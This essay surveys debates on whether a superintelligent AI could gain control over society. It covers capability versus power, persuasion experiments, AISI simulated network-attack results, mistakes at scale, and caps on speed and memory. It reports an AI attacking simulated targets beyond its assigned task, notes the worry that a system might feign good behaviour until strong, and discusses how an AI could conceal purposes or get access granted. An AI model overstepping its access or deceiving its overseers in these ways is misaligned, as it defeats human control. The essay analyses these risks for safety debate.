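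Predictions may become much more accurate without using more variables. Superforecasters outperformed ordinary forecasters, but they probably did not consider vastly more variables, and some spent only a few hours a day on their predictions. Sotala takes this as evidence that modest improvements in a model could produce large improvements in accuracy.

Sotala also questions whether an AI would have to learn slowly from its own experience. Chess players spend more time studying published games and predicting the next move than playing opponents. An AI could similarly test its predictions of human behaviour against recorded conversations. Sotala accepts that some fields, such as physics, would probably need new experiments, but an AI could begin with software security or mathematics, which need fewer.

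Sotala concludes that no AI could make a plan for world conquest that covered every possibility. But an AI might still adapt to events faster than its human opponents, much as a strong player beats a novice without having worked out the whole game in advance. He admits that the size of the advantage is unclear and depends on hardware. He also leaves open how much other AI systems could help people detect and resist a hostile one.

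### The difference between capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the link between intelligence and control in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Prehistoric humans had much the same brains as modern humans but could not alter the planet's climate, because they lacked modern knowledge, tools and institutions. On this view, a highly capable system has little power unless people give it access to money, machines or authority, so society can concentrate on controlling that access.

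Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect people to give untested systems access to anything important. A company that wants an AI to run something important will first see how it performs where failures do less harm. A system that misunderstands instructions or ignores common sense should fail there. Bostrom worries that a system might behave well until it is strong, in which case good performance in minor roles would be weak evidence of how it would behave in major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can study and reduce.

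In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) makes a similar point about human success by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can buy drinks from across the world. Bob's advantage comes from generations of shared discoveries and from systems that let huge numbers of people cooperate.

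A machine somewhat more intelligent than one person would therefore be no match for a society. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann was one of them. Grace allows an exception for problems that depend on the ability of the best individual. If no person can solve a mathematical problem, the first machine to solve it surpasses all of humanity on that problem, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician.

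Copying weakens the comparison with a single genius, since one data centre might run tens of thousands or even millions of copies of a model. Grace agrees that the total amount of machine thought matters. She thinks AI systems could probably take over the world if their combined thinking equalled that of a million present-day civilisations, but probably not if it only slightly exceeded von Neumann's. But most of that thought might go into work for the systems' owners, and the systems may have no wages, property or legal rights with which to build up their own power.

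People would have AI tools too. Grace points out that an AI agent may have only a small advantage over a person using software with the same skills, at least on large and important tasks where a short delay does not matter. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, similarly think that people aided by AI systems with short-term goals could compete with an AI pursuing its own long-term goals. This defence works only if the tools stay under human control and are about as good as the attacker's.

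### Lee on scattered knowledge

In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that chess has misled people. Its rules are simple and both players can see the whole board, so more computing power makes a chess program stronger. Knowledge matters at least as much as computing power in running an organisation or inventing a technology, he argues, and knowledge of one field cannot simply replace knowledge of another. Lee expects many AI systems with different strengths, none able to take over the world.

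Commenters on Understanding AI disagreed about whether a limited system could still be dangerous. One wrote that an AI no more intelligent than a person could run millions of copies of itself around the clock and pay or persuade people to act for it. Another replied that someone would still have to build and test a rocket, for example, however quickly AIs designed it. Engineers need tests because they cannot simulate every atom and may simplify incorrectly, and because a supplier may deliver a part that does not match its specification.

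Another commenter answered that engineers put up new kinds of skyscraper without first building prototypes that collapse, because they can learn from past data. A superintelligence could stay ahead of people without eliminating tests, if it needed few enough and ran them fast enough. Lee's side of the exchange gives good reasons to expect delay, but not to expect that both sides in a conflict would be delayed equally.

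The commenters also discussed how an AI might obtain knowledge that companies have not written down. One argument was that if a stranger asked many employees oddly specific questions, the company would probably notice and tell staff to stop answering. A critic replied that large organisations still fall for fraudulent emails. An attacker often needs only a password or one employee's cooperation, which is much less than it would need to run the company.

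### Ability and success among people

Differences between people give some evidence of how much power intelligence confers, and Grace finds little sign that it overwhelms other advantages. By the estimates she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are more intelligent than average, but not dramatically so. Grace also notes that elephants have not taken control of gnats, despite being more intelligent.

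Sotala cites a study that followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people for decades and found that, even within the most able 1 percent, greater ability went with greater achievement.

| Group | Share with a patent |
|---|---|
| General population | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1 percent | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1 percent | 7.5% |
| Top one in 10,000 | 19% |

These findings are compatible. Income reflects many things besides ability, and an inventor may keep only a small part of an invention's value. Patents are closer to the technical work that could give an AI an advantage, though talented students may also get better teaching and contacts. Neither comparison includes anyone who can work without sleep or copy themselves, so both are weak evidence about an AGI.

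Grace sees little headroom, or room for improvement, in some tasks, such as designing a fork, because existing forks are already nearly as good as they can be. But in competitive tasks, a small improvement can decide who wins even when it creates nothing of value. She imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, with trials ending much as they do now. If only one side had a brilliant AI lawyer, the results would change.

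Grace also warns that the usual argument that AI will cause catastrophe could apply to corporations. Their goals differ from society's, and they can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to destroy humanity. One possible answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes. The argument about AI then has to rely on that difference, not just on superior ability. Grace still considers existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", though she sees no good case that it is overwhelmingly likely.

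### Experiments on persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor think human performance is already close to the limit in some fields that matter for control, because part of the outcome is unpredictable or beyond anyone's influence. They name forecasting and persuasion, though the results on forecasting remain inconclusive. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

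A commenter on Understanding AI gives a reason to expect little of an AI's ability to persuade people. People are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker, and talking in person works better than text, but an AI starts without friends and cannot meet anyone face to face.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional fundraising canvassers in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations.

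If a canvasser raised an average of £1 per conversation, an AI with a threefold advantage would raise £3. The number of conversations could matter more than this ratio, because a canvasser can talk to perhaps a few dozen people in a day, while an operator can run thousands of AI conversations at once.

An earlier study, reported in 2025 by Hackenburg and colleagues, suggests where some of this ability comes from. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models, which changed participants' opinions without befriending them or showing a face. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 percent. Conversations packed with factual claims were the most persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

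The 2026 results are strong evidence that expert human persuaders are not close to the limit. But the results do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction, because people often give to charity willingly. The two had already made this objection to an earlier test, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus. Persuading someone to donate is much easier than persuading an engineer to disable a safety system.

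An AI seeking power might not need people to knowingly act against their own interests. It could offer them ordinary paid work and conceal the work's purpose, or persuade a company to give it more access because that would be profitable. How often this would succeed against people expecting deception is still unknown.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

AISI also measures how far AI models can get in attacking simulated computer networks. One simulation is of a company's network, where a complete attack has 32 steps. A study AISI published in March 2026 compared models released over 18 months. In April, AISI reported results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The table gives the average number of steps each model completed and the number of tokens it could use.

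| Model | Token budget | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 100 million | About 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 100 million | 22 |

Newer models did better with the same budget, and larger budgets also helped. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

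The simulation was easier than a well-defended network because nobody was watching for intruders or trying to remove them, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. A real attacker who gets caught partway through may not be able to finish. AISI therefore said its results did not establish whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

A later AISI test examined what models did without being asked. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test took place entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's filters against harmful cyber activity off. The result matters for the dispute about power because Narayanan and Kapoor's approach depends on systems staying within the access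 that people give them.

To take control of a society, an AI would have to combine its skills over months, keep enough hardware running, and recover when people discovered part of what it was doing. High scores on separate tests do not show that it could do this. Suppose a plan has five stages, each with an 80 percent chance of success. If one failure ends the plan, it has about a 33 percent chance of succeeding. If the system can try each stage twice, each stage has a 96 percent chance and the whole plan about 82 percent. The plan's chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether failures alert the defenders, which tests without defenders cannot measure.

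Tests can also mislead when people have to carry out the work. In the laboratory trial with novices, for example, AI advice helped much less than experts had expected. Low scores don't prove that a system is safe either, because better instructions or a larger budget may reveal abilities that a test missed.

### Mistakes by a system with wide reach

A system can cause a catastrophe without defeating anyone. The LessWrong post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* argues that even a superintelligence would be fallible, and that mistakes by a system with wide reach could have serious consequences. On this view, the limits in the shared-limits argument are a source of danger. An agent with incomplete information can misjudge a situation, and one that cannot predict a chaotic system may start a process it cannot stop.

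Software with no harmful goals and nothing like general intelligence has already done serious damage through errors, because it controlled large trades or ran on many computers. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

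If a system makes *N* decisions and a fraction *p* of them are seriously wrong, it makes on average

*N* × *p*

serious mistakes. A person who makes 100 important decisions a year and gets 1 percent seriously wrong makes one such mistake a year. A system that makes a billion decisions a year and gets one in a million wrong makes 1,000. It is 10,000 times as reliable per decision, but it does more damage if its mistakes are as costly as the person's.

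Greater reliability can even increase the total number of serious errors, because people trust reliable systems with more decisions. The software company that doubled its output with AI, for example, had people check a smaller share of its changes. If the error rate falls to a tenth while the number of decisions grows a thousandfold, the number of serious errors rises a hundredfold.

Copies of one model add a further risk because they make the same errors. If 1,000 doctors each misread one scan in 1,000, their errors affect different patients, but if 1,000 copies of a program all misread the same kind of scan, every patient with that kind of scan gets the wrong result.

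Fallibility also helps people defend themselves, because a hostile system might reveal itself through a clumsy early attempt, and they could then shut it down or change their defences. This helps most when the first mistake is small enough to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend safeguards that keep mistakes small, such as automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when prices fall too fast. These safeguards can work even if nobody knows why the system made the error.

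### Imposing human-like limits by design

If an AGI does not naturally have human limits, developers could try to add them, as Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy proposed in *Building Safer AGI by Introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). They called a system "artificially stupid" at a task when its designers deliberately restrict it to match human ability. They reviewed the limits of human thought and recommended caps on an AGI's memory, processing speed and hardware.

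A speed cap would make supervision easier. A model that writes 80 tokens per second produces about 216,000 words an hour, which would take a person about 15 hours to read. At five tokens per second, it would produce 13,500 words an hour, which one person could read in just under an hour. A supervisor could then follow the written reasoning as it appeared and interrupt the model before it acted. This assumes that the text reflects how the model reaches its decisions and that the supervisor understands it.

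A memory cap would make it harder for a system to keep track of a complicated plan, and a hardware cap would limit how many copies it could run. Both caps are needed, because if an operator can start a million copies, the group can do far more than one person even when each copy runs at human speed.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that a slow system may still reason better than people. A chess grandmaster who takes as long over each move as an amateur will still usually win. Bostrom's category of quality superintelligence covers this possibility, since it requires much better thinking than a human's but only human speed. A speed cap would therefore remove only one of a system's advantages.

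A fixed hardware cap also limits a system less as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given task falls fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same hardware can do about 1,000 times as much of that task after five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold a system at the same level. Developers would have a commercial reason to resist, since speed and memory are among the main things that make AI useful.

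Restricting a system's access, as Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, preserves more of this usefulness. A company can let a model prepare payments at full speed but require a person to approve them, or let it read a database but not change it. These restrictions limit the model's power directly, however intelligent it is. They fail if the model can break through them or persuade someone to remove them, so they have to withstand the abilities that AISI and Hackenburg's group are measuring.
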